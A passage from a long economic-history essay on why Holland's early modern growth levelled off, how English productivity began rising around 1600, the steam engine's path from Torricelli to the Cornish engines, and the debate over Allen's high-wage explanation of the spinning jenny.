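| 1500 | 1,141 | 0.07 |
| 1550 | 1,306 | 0.27 |
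| 1600 | 1,825 | 0.67 |
| 1650 | 1,671 | −0.18 |
| 1700 | 1,849 | 0.20 |
| 1750 | 1,877 | 0.03 |
| 1800 | 1,974 | 0.10 |

Nearly two thirds of the rise came in the half-century after the Black Death and the half-century before 1600. For Holland alone, Goldstone calculates that income per person rose by 56 per cent between the 1540s and the 1590s, or 0.9 per cent a year, while the population grew by 37 per cent. In 1800 to 1807, income per person was only 4.4 per cent above its 1590s level. Goldstone considers this a classic efflorescence.

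Van Zanden and Bolt reply in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* that he picked the peaks and troughs that suit his argument. They instead fitted trend lines to all the yearly estimates and found growth of 0.23 per cent a year for 1353 to 1572, 0.21 per cent for 1573 to 1648 and 0.17 per cent for 1649 to 1807. They see no sign of a cycle.

But a trend line also depends on where it starts. The last one begins just after the peace with Spain in 1648, when the economy shrank sharply, partly because the government cut spending on the army and navy. Growth of 0.17 per cent a year over the following 158 years adds up to about 30 per cent, and most of that was recovery from the contraction. At 0.2 per cent a year, income takes about 350 years to double, so neither reading amounts to sustained growth of the modern kind. On both readings, Holland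 kept most of what it had gained.

The average also hides much hardship. Holland's population fell from 876,000 in the 1670s to about 750,000 after 1800, which kept income per person up while total output stagnated. Goldstone quotes an earlier study, co-written by van Zanden himself, that describes the economy of Holland's ports and industrial towns around 1800 as "running full-speed backwards".

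### Herring, sawmills, polders and peat

Holland's economic rise began with a decline in grain farming. In the fourteenth century its farmers grew grain on drained peat, which shrinks as it dries, so the fields sank towards the water level and harvests fell sharply from the 1370s. Farmers turned to butter and cheese, and many country people took up fishing, shipping, peat digging or spinning. Farming fell from more than half of Holland's output in the 1340s to less than a fifth around 1490. By 1510 to 1514, before Stevin was born, the economy was already very modern, according to van Zanden's *Taking the measure of the early modern economy* (2002).

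From the fifteenth century, fishermen gutted, salted and barrelled their catch aboard large ships called herring busses, so they could stay out for weeks without the fish spoiling. In the 1590s, shipbuilders developed the fluyt, a long, round-bellied cargo ship with simple rigging and few or no guns, which needed fewer sailors for each ton it carried.

Cornelis Corneliszoon designed a wind-powered sawmill in the same decade. The sails turned a crankshaft, which moved a frame of saws up and down. Another gear in his 1597 patent pushed the log forward as the saws cut, according to the design magazine Core77. *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (Cooney, 1998) reports that a mill sawed in four or five days what took sixty days by hand. There were 83 such mills north of Amsterdam by 1630. The number peaked at 450 in 1731, with more than half along the river Zaan, where shipyards bought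 the planks.

Windmills also drained lakes. Each mill could lift water only a metre or two, so engineers placed several in a row, each raising the water to the next. Such projects increased Holland's farmland by about 30 per cent between 1540 and 1807, according to *Invention, Entrepreneurship and Prosperity* (ten Raa, Mohnen and colleagues, 2013).

Windmills could not supply heat. According to Resilience, an environmental website, the Dutch also made glass and bricks, refined sugar, boiled soap and brewed beer long after they had cut down most of their forests. They burned peat, which they could ship cheaply to the towns by canal. *Four centuries of peat extraction in the North of the Netherlands, 1550-1950* estimates that the northern bogs and fens alone supplied 3.5 billion gigajoules over that period, an average each year of about as much energy as 300,000 tonnes of coal.

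The sawmill, the most famous of these machines, probably came too late to explain the rise in incomes. Corneliszoon built his first one when Goldstone's half-century of growth was almost over. The number of sawmills increased more than fivefold between 1630 and 1731, while income per person did not rise. The mills made planks and ships cheaper, but like Roman watermills they brought a one-time gain in a small part of the economy.

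Estimates of total factor productivity fit this pattern. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen find that it grew by about 0.65 per cent a year between 1540 and 1620, but by less than 0.1 per cent a year between 1665 and 1800. They estimate that it fell by 1 per cent a year between 1620 and 1665, which is probably too pessimistic, because 1620 fell in a boom during a truce with Spain and 1665 saw the outbreak of a war with England. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) also dates the strong growth to the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries.

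### Did Dutch science help Dutch industry?

The best example in favour is Stevin, who held patents on drainage mills and calculated how much water they should lift. Schaeffler's *Powered by the wind*, an article in an engineering company's magazine, says his gearing calculations made windmills 30 per cent more efficient. It gives no measurements for that figure, but Stevin clearly applied mathematics to one of the country's main machines.

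Corneliszoon's sawmill is the best counterexample to the claim that Dutch inventions depended on science. He was a hand sawyer and millwright. The mill needed a crank, good carpentry and knowledge of sawing, so he could have built it without reading Stevin.

The most celebrated Dutch science did even less for production. Huygens hoped that his clocks would let sailors find their longitude, but the motion of a ship upset the pendulum. His early work toward the steam engine brought no engine to Dutch workshops in his lifetime. Nobody found a practical use for Leeuwenhoek's discovery of bacteria for about two centuries. Scientists and craftsmen sometimes worked on the same problems, but craftsmen developed most of the techniques that made the country rich.

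### Why growth levelled off

One explanation for the stagnation of the Dutch economy is that peat limited its growth and it failed to switch to coal. Later historians proposed this after J. W. de Zeeuw argued in 1978 that peat had made the Golden Age possible. Saelens (2023), in *Industrial energy consumption in the urban Low Countries*, tested the explanation by comparing Leiden with Ghent, in the south, where coal became cheap in the eighteenth century. He estimated each industry's fuel use by multiplying its output, taken from tax records, by a fixed amount of fuel per unit. Brewers, sugar refiners, glassmakers and textile producers in both cities had largely switched to coal by the end of the seventeenth century, although Leiden as a whole still got most of its energy from peat.

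Saelens's method misses any improvement in how efficiently people burned fuel, and Leiden's manufacturers may have paid more for their coal. But they could get coal, so a shortage of heat does not explain the plateau. The Dutch had not run out of wind either, since they kept building sawmills until 1731. Wind still supplied 90 per cent of the power used in Dutch industry in 1850, according to Wind-Works' *Was the Zaanstreek the Birthplace of the Industrial Revolution?*. A windmill stops in calm weather and cannot be made much more powerful. These limits may have held back later growth, but they were already present in 1590.

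Foreign trade restrictions and wars better explain why total Dutch output stalled than why income per person stopped rising. From 1651 the English Navigation Acts kept Dutch ships out of much of England's trade, and France raised its tariffs in the 1660s. Both policies contributed to wars. The damage was serious because trade and shipping made up about 31 per cent of Holland's output. Total output, which grew until the 1640s, hardly grew for a century afterwards. But income per person had stopped rising decades before these policies began, and much of its fastest growth had come during a war with Spain.

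The wars also left huge debts. By 1713 interest payments took most of Holland's tax revenue, and taxes on everyday goods such as bread and beer raised the wages employers had to pay. This probably made Dutch exports less competitive, but it too came long after the plateau began. Interest rates stayed low, so government borrowing did not make credit scarce either.

Wealthy Dutch families increasingly lent their money abroad, especially to Britain, but this does not seem to have deprived businesses at home of capital. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen estimate that the capital stock grew by 0.22 per cent a year between 1720 and 1800 while the population fell by 0.30 per cent a year, so capital per person rose by about half a per cent a year. Average schooling had also doubled since the 1550s, from one year to two. These increases brought only small gains, as one would expect if capital and education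 complement new techniques and new techniques had become scarce. Investors probably sent their money abroad because they saw few good uses for it at home.

Guilds may also have held back growth, since they could keep out new methods to protect their members. But Prak and van Zanden argue in *Pioneers of Capitalism* that guilds and similar bodies helped make market transactions secure. The sawmills spread mainly in the countryside, where Cooney suggests there may have been fewer craft restrictions. Resistance to machines did not depend on Dutch guilds, since hand sawyers in London smashed a new sawmill at Limehouse in 1768. Guilds may have slowed change in some urban trades, but they did not stop the republic's most important mechanised industry.

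### Technical leadership without growth

If the historian Karel Davids is right, the Dutch lost their technical lead far too late for that to have caused the plateau. Klein's *Dutch Treat* (2009) quotes William TeBrake's review of Davids's book, *The Rise and Decline of Dutch Technological Leadership* (2008). According to the review, Dutch leadership began to peak only in the late seventeenth century, when the economy was already declining, and England did not take over until after 1780.

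The Dutch could remain technological leaders after their patent grants peaked in the 1620s and 1630s, because leadership is relative. Davids counts a country as a leader if it initiates new techniques in many fields, and the Dutch could keep doing that while inventing less than before, as long as their neighbours invented even less. Their lead also became less profitable. Ten Raa and colleagues note that competitors learned to copy Dutch techniques, and once a French or English shipyard could do the same work, the Dutch could no longer charge as much for it.

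Ten Raa and colleagues also tried to measure how much invention contributed to productivity. In their draft, a 10 per cent larger stock of patents goes with productivity that is 0.3 or 0.5 per cent higher, because the text and the table give different figures. Patents, trade and productivity all rose and fell together, so these estimates cannot show which caused the others.

It is harder to explain why invention slowed. Davids thinks markets explain only part of the slowdown, and that culture and institutions also mattered, including how openly people shared knowledge. According to ten Raa and colleagues, he also finds that the production of useful knowledge became separated from industry. This separation fits Mokyr's theory well, but it may be a result of the slowdown as much as a cause, because a stagnant industry gives scholars fewer problems to work on.

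### Was this already a modern economy?

Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude deny that the republic was missing anything fundamental. In *The First Modern Economy* (1997), they call an economy modern if it has reasonably free markets, farming productive enough to support many other occupations, a state that protects property and free movement, and technology and consumer habits that can support continued development. They argue that the republic met all these conditions, went through a full cycle of modern growth between 1500 and 1815, and slowed for ordinary reasons such as high costs, foreign competition and protectionism.

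Van Zanden and van Leeuwen broadly agree with de Vries and van der Woude, but think they underestimated how well Holland did after 1670. The evidence that Holland had modern markets and institutions is strong. But if de Vries and van der Woude are right, such institutions are not enough to keep growth going, which counts against explaining Britain's success mainly by its property rights and Parliament. The wars, tariffs and heavy debts that de Vries and van der Woude blame for the plateau also don't explain why it lasted so long. Later economies have had the same problems and resumed growing within a decade or two, whereas Holland took more than 150 years to move clearly past its old peak.

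After 1807, income per person in the Netherlands doubled in about a century, while the previous doubling had taken more than 350 years. Reformers had by then abolished the guilds and merged the provinces' finances, which may have helped. But the Dutch could now also buy steam engines, railways and machinery that engineers abroad had developed, which no reform in the 1690s could have given them.

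## Britain, 1600 to 1870: the growth that did not stop

England's productivity grew by only about 0.2 per cent a year between 1600 and 1800, less than a third of Holland's rate in its best decades, but it kept growing and then sped up after 1800. The English figures come from *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), which uses wages and population to estimate when growth started.

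### Separating productivity from plague

Wages are a poor measure of productivity before 1800 because they rose whenever disease killed many workers. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and real wages (what a day's pay could buy) rose steeply. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen. In the 1630s both were almost exactly the same as in the 1300s. This suggests that productivity had not risen, because if it had, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more.

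Bouscasse and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. They took the daily wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of the population, averaged over each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. They then had to find out how far wages fall when the population grows and productivity stays the same. The Black Death let them estimate this, because it changed the population suddenly and for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. On this evidence, each 1 per cent rise in population lowers wages by about 0.7 per cent. For small changes, that gives a simple rule:

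growth in productivity = growth in real wages + 0.7 × growth in population

Suppose the population grows by 10 per cent and real wages stay the same. If productivity had not changed, wages would have fallen by about 7 per cent, so productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent. The full model also includes capital and the effect of wages on population growth.

In the full model, productivity did not grow at all between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 (margin of error 1 to 4 per cent), and by about 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860 (margin of error 3 to 8 per cent). Nobody at the time could have noticed growth of 2 per cent a decade, but over two centuries it raises productivity by almost half.

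The starting date is less certain than these figures make it look. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59 per cent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it began before 1680. The fuller versions support 1600 more strongly.

The economist James Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When Did Growth Begin?”*, objects that the method treats medieval England as a competitive market in which employers paid workers what their labour added to output. Many people farmed common land or held their plots by custom. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that the estimates would not change if employers held wages down by a constant proportion. If wages gradually rose towards the competitive level as workers became freer, the model would wrongly treat that rise as productivity growth. But serfdom had largely gone by 1500, so the error should appear before 1600, when the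 estimates show no growth.

The number of days people worked is another weak point. When Bouscasse and colleagues add estimates of working days, the two growth rates rise to 3 and 6 per cent a decade, but the date does not change. An increase in days worked may also explain part of the disagreement with Broadberry's estimates, in which British income per person kept most of the gains it made after the Black Death. Daily wages fell in the sixteenth century, but yearly incomes fell less if people worked more days.

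An older series by Gregory Clark implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the difference to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series, which created a false fall of about 22 per cent in the 1540s. Clark later corrected the error.

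### How land came to matter less

After 1760 output grew much faster than productivity, because the economy depended less and less on land. In 1700 England and Wales used about 169 petajoules of energy a year, half of it from coal. Most of the rest came from firewood, draught animals and human muscle, all of which needed land to grow wood, fodder or food. By 1850 they used 1,835 petajoules a year, 92 per cent of it from coal, while the energy from all other sources had less than doubled.

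Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more land would have raised England's output by 0.54 per cent before 1760 but by only 0.29 per cent in 1860, which means that production had come to depend less on land. They infer this largely from rents. If land had remained as important, rents would have soared as population and capital grew on the same amount of land, but they rose only modestly. On these estimates, doubling the population would have cut wages by 38 per cent before 1760 and by 27 per cent in 1860. The smaller effect mattered greatly because England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

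To explain how wages could rise while the population soared in the early nineteenth century, Bouscasse and colleagues need productivity growth of 16 per cent a decade if they hold the importance of land constant, but only 5 per cent if they let it fall. Invention could still have mattered as much under the lower figure, because an engine that burns coal is as much an invention as a better plough. They acknowledge that whether such an engine counts as productivity growth or as a change in the structure of the economy depends on how detailed the model is.

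The declining importance of land also raised the limit on incomes. In their model, higher wages speed up population growth only a little, so even modest productivity growth can keep wages high for centuries, as in an efflorescence, before population growth catches up and wages stop rising. Productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually have raised real wages about fourfold if land had remained as important as it was before 1760, but nineteenfold if land was only as important as it was in 1860.

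### Growth before 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the settlement that followed, in which Crown, Parliament and courts shared power, laid the foundation for growth by making property secure. The new estimates make it hard to believe that growth began this way. In the simplest version of the model, productivity had already risen by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680. Nor did growth jump after the settlement, since productivity grew by 4.2 per cent a decade in the forty years before 1680 and by 4.5 per cent a decade afterwards.

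Robinson replies that 1688 was only one part of a long process. The Tudors had rebuilt the government in the 1530s, Parliament had restricted royal monopolies in 1623, and more people voted in the early seventeenth century than in the eighteenth. This is reasonable, but a process that lasted more than 150 years is compatible with growth starting at almost any date. Robinson also points out that nobody has explained why productivity began to rise around 1600. Better crop rotations came too late to explain it, and the cold climate should have hurt harvests.

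The date is just as much a problem for the view that science started British growth. In 1600 Galileo had not yet turned a telescope to the sky, and Newton published his laws of motion only in 1687. Incomes in Greece, Iraq and China had also risen before the best science there. Science may still have kept British growth going once it had begun, and the steam engine is the best machine for testing that idea.

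### From air pressure to the mine pump

Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and stood it upside down in a dish. A column about 76 centimetres high stayed in the tube because the weight of the atmosphere pressing on the mercury in the dish balanced it. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), a summary of work by the economic historian Robert Allen, Guericke showed in 1672 that this weight could do work. He removed the air from behind a piston in a cylinder, and the atmosphere drove the piston in. The idea came entirely from science, though demonstrating it required craftsmen who could make glass tubes and airtight pumps. The device had no market because pumping out the air took at least as much work as the piston gave back.

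Christiaan Huygens therefore looked for an easier way to make a vacuum. He thought of driving the air out of a cylinder by exploding gunpowder in it, and employed the French inventor Denis Papin to work on the idea. Papin realised that steam might do better. Water expands about 1,700 times when it boils, so steam that condenses in a closed cylinder leaves a near vacuum. Papin built a simple piston and cylinder that worked this way some time between 1690 and 1695, according to Matt Ridley's history of invention, *How Innovation Works*. He earned his living from posts at learned societies and universities, and never got a full-sized engine into regular use.

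Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built his first successful steam engine near Dudley Castle in 1712, after about fourteen years of development, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*. The turning point came when he sprayed cold water inside the cylinder, which condensed the steam much faster than cooling the outside. The engine had a cylinder 53 centimetres across and lifted 45 litres of water from a depth of 47 metres twelve times a minute. That is about 5.5 horsepower, or the steady work of some 55 labourers.

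Nobody has shown that Newcomen read Papin. He may have learned what condensing steam could do from Thomas Savery, who had patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698. Still, Cohen (2009) starts from Newcomen's engine to argue, in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, that the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without the Scientific Revolution. The case is strong for this one machine, because engineers had known pistons and cylinders since Ctesibius, but nobody used the atmosphere to drive a piston until after Guericke's experiments, and a working engine followed within decades. The timing is not proof, since large metal cylinders and deep coal mines had also appeared by then.

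The engine sold mainly to coal mines, where fuel was cheapest. The metal mines of Cornwall had to bring in their coal, and each large engine there burned £3,000 worth a year, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*. Many of the engines therefore went to the coalfield around Newcastle. William Brown, an engineer there, supervised the building of twenty-four between 1757 and 1776, most of them in that district. Newcomen himself probably built only six or seven, according to the Hopkin Thomas Project.

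### Smeaton, Watt and Carnot

Engineers compared steam engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot on a bushel of coal. The table converts duty into modern measures, using the 94-pound bushel given in Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers* and assuming 30 megajoules of heat per kilogram of coal.

| Engines | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour (kg) | Heat turned into work (%) |
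|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1774 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall, 1793 | 19.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Average Cornish engine, nineteenth century | 60 | 1.4 | 6.4 |

Even the engines in the first row were about sixty times as efficient as the replica of Hero's sphere. But Pole judged that Newcomen's design hardly improved for half a century after about 1720. People tried new boilers, but nobody seems to have thought of changing the engine itself. Craftsmen working on their own had stopped making much progress on the steam engine, as had happened with so many earlier inventions.

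John Smeaton ended the standstill by working out the duty of the fifteen Newcastle engines and then experimenting to find better proportions for the design. The engine he built on these results at Long Benton colliery in 1774 had twice the duty of the one it replaced, which had a duty of only 4.6 million, according to Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery*. Smeaton had no theory of heat. He took the method of controlled experiment from science and relied on craftsmen for the rest, and the need to drain flooded mines created demand for the engines.

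James Watt made scientific instruments for the University of Glasgow, where he repaired a model of Newcomen's engine in the winter of 1763 to 1764. He found that the model wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder, which a spray of cold water chilled at every stroke. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from science. Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow, discovered latent heat, the heat water absorbs as it turns into steam without getting hotter, and explained it to Watt. Watt later denied that this theory had led him to the condenser, but he credited Black with teaching him how to reason and experiment. Craft was just as necessary, because steam leaked past the piston in a roughly made cylinder. Watt's engine became practical only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson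 invented a machine that could bore cylinders accurately.

The best market for Watt's engine was in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a third of the money they saved on fuel. According to *The Cornish Pumping Engine*, Watt's engines did nearly three times as much work per unit of coal as earlier engines. A mine that had been spending £3,000 a year on coal would have spent about £1,000, and paid Boulton and Watt about £670 of the £2,000 it saved. Smeaton concluded that Watt's engines did twice as much work per unit of coal as his own improved ones, and asked for permission to add the separate condenser to engines he had already built, as Pole recounts.

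After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers raised the steam pressure and let the steam do more work by expanding. From about 1811 a group of mine owners paid for monthly reports on each engine's duty, the work it did per bushel of coal, so everyone could see which designs worked best. The average duty eventually reached 60 million foot-pounds, by Molesworth's figure, three times that of Watt's engines.

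The theory came later, in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who acknowledged that the best engines were in Cornwall, argued that an engine gets its work from heat passing from a hot body to a cold one, and that the two temperatures set an upper limit on its efficiency. In the modern version, the limit is one minus the ratio of the colder temperature to the hotter, both measured from absolute zero. If the condenser is at 40°C, steam at 100°C can turn at most 16 per cent of its heat into work, and steam at 150°C at most 26 per cent. This explained why hot, high-pressure steam saved fuel, but the Cornish engineers had already found by trial that it did. Carnot's work became useful later, in the 1890s, when Rudolf Diesel used it as the starting point for his engine design.

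### How much science the early Industrial Revolution used

The steam engine is the strongest evidence that science drove industrial growth, but it was not yet the most important machine. *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* (Ó Gráda, 2014) reviews a book by the historian Margaret Jacob, who gives science a central role. The review points to textiles, which made up about half of British industrial output throughout the eighteenth century. James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton, who invented the main spinning machines, all came from modest backgrounds, and all the major breakthroughs in cotton spinning came before steam power.

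Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr collected data on the careers of 759 "tweakers", people who improved existing inventions. Fewer than a quarter had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship, and one in seven belonged to a learned society. Two of the 124 textile tweakers active before 1800 became members of the Royal Society, compared with 31 of 73 instrument makers. France was still ahead of Britain in applied science around 1800 but did not industrialise first.

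In 1800, British industry drew 170,000 horsepower from steam, water and wind, of which steam supplied only 35,000. Steam did not catch up with water until about 1830. Its small share is also relevant to the falling importance of land, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute mainly to steam. Even if all the engines of 1800 had run day and night and burned as much coal as the Newcastle engines of 1769, they would have used only about a third of the coal that England and Wales consumed. The rest heated homes, furnaces and vats. People had burned coal for heat long before Torricelli, although they could not have dug as much as they did by 1800 without steam pumps.

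Some of Ó Gráda's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. He cites Charles Tennant's bleaching powder of 1799 as a product of trial and error that any observant craftsman could have discovered. But a craftsman could have discovered it that way because chemists had already done the earlier steps. Tennant made the powder from chlorine, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele had isolated in 1774, and Claude-Louis Berthollet had shown that chlorine bleaches cloth.

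Mokyr accepts much of the objection and shifts the argument to a later date. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (2002), he argues that the famous inventions of 1760 to 1800 could have petered out, as earlier improvements in ships, firearms and pumps had. In his view, progress instead sped up after 1820, which was new, as people learned more about why their techniques worked. His examples include high-pressure steam, the self-acting spinning mule of 1825, the use of heated air in blast furnaces from 1829, and the telegraph.

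The telegraph is much better evidence for his view than the self-acting mule. Richard Roberts built the mule, and Ó Gráda counts him among the inventors who worked by tinkering. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that a wire carrying a current turned a compass needle, and physicists soon worked out how electricity and magnetism are connected. Inventors had already designed telegraphs that used visual signals or the chemical effects of electricity, but the electromagnetic telegraph depended on Ørsted's discovery rather than on improvements to either design.

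Ó Gráda finds it plausible that science contributed to growth in the later nineteenth century, but much less so before 1830 or 1840. He and Mokyr therefore disagree mainly about a few decades. It is harder to tell whether growth would have faded without science. English productivity had by then been rising for two centuries with little help from science, so growth would not necessarily have stopped. But that growth was slow, and even a valuable machine could easily go decades with little improvement, as Newcomen's engine did for fifty years. By 1870 British industry had 2.06 million steam horsepower, almost sixty times as much as in 1800. Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) attributes two fifths of the growth in British labour productivity between 1850 and 1870 to steam.

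## Why Britain: coal, wages, craftsmen and beliefs put to the test

France is the hardest case for any explanation of Britain's lead. It had more than twice as many people as Britain, was ahead in applied science around 1800, and had a large cotton industry. In 1786 France imported 11 million pounds of raw cotton and Britain 18 million. If France shared a factor that supposedly set Britain apart, that factor can't explain Britain's lead by itself. Economists have tested most of the main explanations with data on wages, cities and counties.

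### What a spinning jenny would earn

Robert Allen argues that the British invented machines because British labour was expensive while coal and capital were cheap. His best-known example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, an illiterate hand-loom weaver in Lancashire, built in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. To spin several at once, Hargreaves stood a row of spindles upright, turned them all with one wheel, and drew out the threads with a sliding bar fitted with clamps. The idea was simple, and Allen doubts that developing it cost more than £500, so he thinks the important question is where such a machine would have paid for itself.

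Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, treats the jenny as an investment by a woman who spins at home:

1. She buys a jenny with 24 spindles, which lasts ten years. Repairs cost a tenth of its price each year.
2. Before buying it, she spun for 40 per cent of a 250-day working year, or 100 full days.
3. The jenny triples what she can spin in an hour, so she produces the same amount of yarn in 33 days and saves 67.
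4. Each day saved is worth a spinner's daily wage. The return is the interest rate at which ten years of savings, after repairs, are worth exactly what she paid.

In Britain the jenny cost 840 pence and a spinner earned 6¼ pence a day. She saved 417 pence a year and spent 84 on repairs, a return of 38 per cent. In France the jenny cost 2,800 sous and the daily wage was 9 sous. The French spinner saved 600 sous a year and spent 280 on repairs, a return of 2.5 per cent. Other investments at the time earned about 15 per cent. Allen calculates a loss of 5.2 per cent a year for India, but he had no Indian price for a jenny and assumed that women earned half as much as men.

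Manufacturers and spinners behaved as the calculation predicts. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. Ignorance does not explain the gap, because John Holker, an English exile who was the French government's inspector of foreign manufactures, had sent his son to Lancashire for a jenny in 1771 and then promoted copies of it.

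But high wages are only part of the difference. At the exchange rate Allen uses, two sous to the penny, British spinners earned 39 per cent more than French ones, while a jenny cost 67 per cent more in France. The table starts with Allen's two main results, then repeats his French calculation with one figure changed at a time.

| Case | Return per year (%) |
|---|---|
| Britain | 38 |
| France | 2.5 |
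| France, if spinners earned British wages | 15 |
| France, if the jenny cost as little as in Britain | 22 |
| France, if spinners worked full days all year | 42 |

On these figures, the jenny was unprofitable in France more because machines were expensive than because labour was cheap. That fits awkwardly with an argument named after high wages, although Allen has always said that the relevant measure is the wage relative to the cost of capital. The prices are also rough, because he found one price per country, for larger workshop jennies, and halved it.

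The last row is a bigger problem. The jenny isn't worth buying in France largely because Allen assumes that French women spun for only 100 days' worth of time a year. He has some evidence for part-time work in England, where an observer in the 1790s wrote that a woman with a family could spin about 40 per cent as much as one without. A French spinner who worked full time would have profited greatly from a jenny, as long as she could find other paid work for the days it saved her.

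Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese raised a related objection in 2011, arguing that a woman with a jenny would have worked the same hours and sold more yarn, making the machine profitable in both countries. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepts that this is more realistic but says the jenny was still unprofitable in France, because more yarn also requires more carding (combing the fibres straight) and reeling. By his figures, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of work by hand, of which spinning took one day. If a jenny makes spinning three times as fast, the whole job still takes 1.4 days, so output per day rises by less than half because carding becomes the bottleneck.

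### How much did spinners earn?

Allen (2015), in *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution*, also used wages to explain why spinning machines appeared when they did. He argues that women's wages rose around 1700 and made such machines much more profitable. In his series, spinners earned 8 pence a day for much of the eighteenth century and 12 pence in the early 1770s.

In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider checked this against 2,554 observations of spinners' pay, which they collected from account books, workhouses, spinning schools and contemporary writers. Most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day. Pay rose by only 0.3 per cent a year over more than two centuries, with no marked increase before the jenny. The writers earlier historians had relied on gave higher figures than the account books did.

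Employers found more spinners without paying them more. Thomas Griggs, a cloth manufacturer on the border of Essex and Suffolk, used about 400 spinners in 22 parishes. In Suffolk, yarn makers met once a year to fix the rate for spinning. Humphries and Schneider suggest that inventors were trying to improve the uneven quality of hand-spun yarn and to use the cheap labour of women and children. Allen replies that cheap female labour would have discouraged the jenny. Women operated both the jenny and the wheel, he argues, so the lower their wages, the less money the machine could save by replacing some of their time.

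His main reply is that these women worked part time. Forty per cent of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, close to what Humphries and Schneider found. He also objects that many of their spinners were learners or paupers, who would have been slow. He supports his claim that a competent woman could spin a pound of cotton a day with an American government inquiry of the 1890s, which tracked down people who remembered working by hand. Their answers imply 1.15 days per pound.

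Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answer that poor women had every reason to spin as much as they could, and that many of the recorded wages were for full days. More than 1,500 new observations confirmed their earlier result. They add that the merchants who supplied the fibre paid by the pound, so a merchant's labour cost was the same whether a pound took one day or two. The rate per pound had been falling slowly relative to the cost of living.

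The argument about hours matters less for Britain than either side implies. In Allen's formula, 8 pence a day for 100 days gives the same return as 3.2 pence a day for 250 days, because both come to 800 pence a year. The jenny would have been profitable in Britain either way. The hours matter for France, where a full year's work at 9 sous a day would have made the machine profitable too. Humphries and Schneider point out that nobody has yet collected French spinners' wages from payment records in the same way.

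Humphries and Schneider have the stronger argument on timing, since even Allen has dropped the 12-pence peak from his latest graph. But their series has limited coverage where it matters most. Only 127 observations date from before 1730, and 748 of the 751 for the 1730s come from East Anglia. Only 23 observations overall are identified as cotton, the fibre that Hargreaves's machine spun.

### Builders' pay in London

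The wider claim that Britain was a high-wage economy relies heavily on figures for London builders' wages. Judy Stephenson went back to the building-site records for *Real contracts and mistaken wages* (2016) and found that the "day wages" historians had copied from the accounts of Westminster Abbey, Greenwich Hospital and similar institutions were what large contractors charged their clients. The mason Edward Strong, for example, ran a business that took in more than £77,000 for work on St Paul's Cathedral and the City churches. After subtracting the contractors' margin, Stephenson puts workers' actual pay 20 to 30 per cent below the usual figures, which would make London wages lower than Amsterdam's.

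In *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770* (2018), Stephenson adds that many of the "unskilled" labourers in the records were semi-skilled, and that truly unskilled men often earned little more than half the accepted wage. Allen replies that her records show two groups: masters, who earned the rate he had used, and journeymen, who earned 15 per cent less. Averaging the two lowers his figure for craftsmen by 8 per cent, and similar reasoning lowers his figure for labourers by 17 per cent. He also says that most builders worked for piece rates and may have earned more than the day rate. In *Mistaken wages* (2019), Stephenson accepts that piece rates matter but denies that they rescue the high-wage thesis. She concludes that English wages were no higher than those elsewhere in Europe.

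Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution* that workers' take-home pay does not necessarily show what labour cost a firm. A firm that hired its men directly paid the lower wage that Stephenson found, while one that used a contractor paid the higher rate.

Allen estimates that eighteenth-century wages, relative to the cost of capital, were up to two and a half times as high in England as in France. Lower English wages would narrow this gap, but by proportionally less than the fall in wages, because builders' wages also affect the cost of capital. He assumes that labour makes up half the price of a machine or a mill, so if English wages were 25 per cent lower, machines would have been cheaper too, and the ratio of wages to the cost of capital would fall by only 13 per cent. The largest gap with France would then be about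 2.2 times. Even if English wages were half what Allen thought, it would be about 1.8 times. Stephenson's evidence is strong against the claim that Londoners were unusually well paid, but weaker against the claim that machines were a better investment in England.

### Coalfields and growing cities

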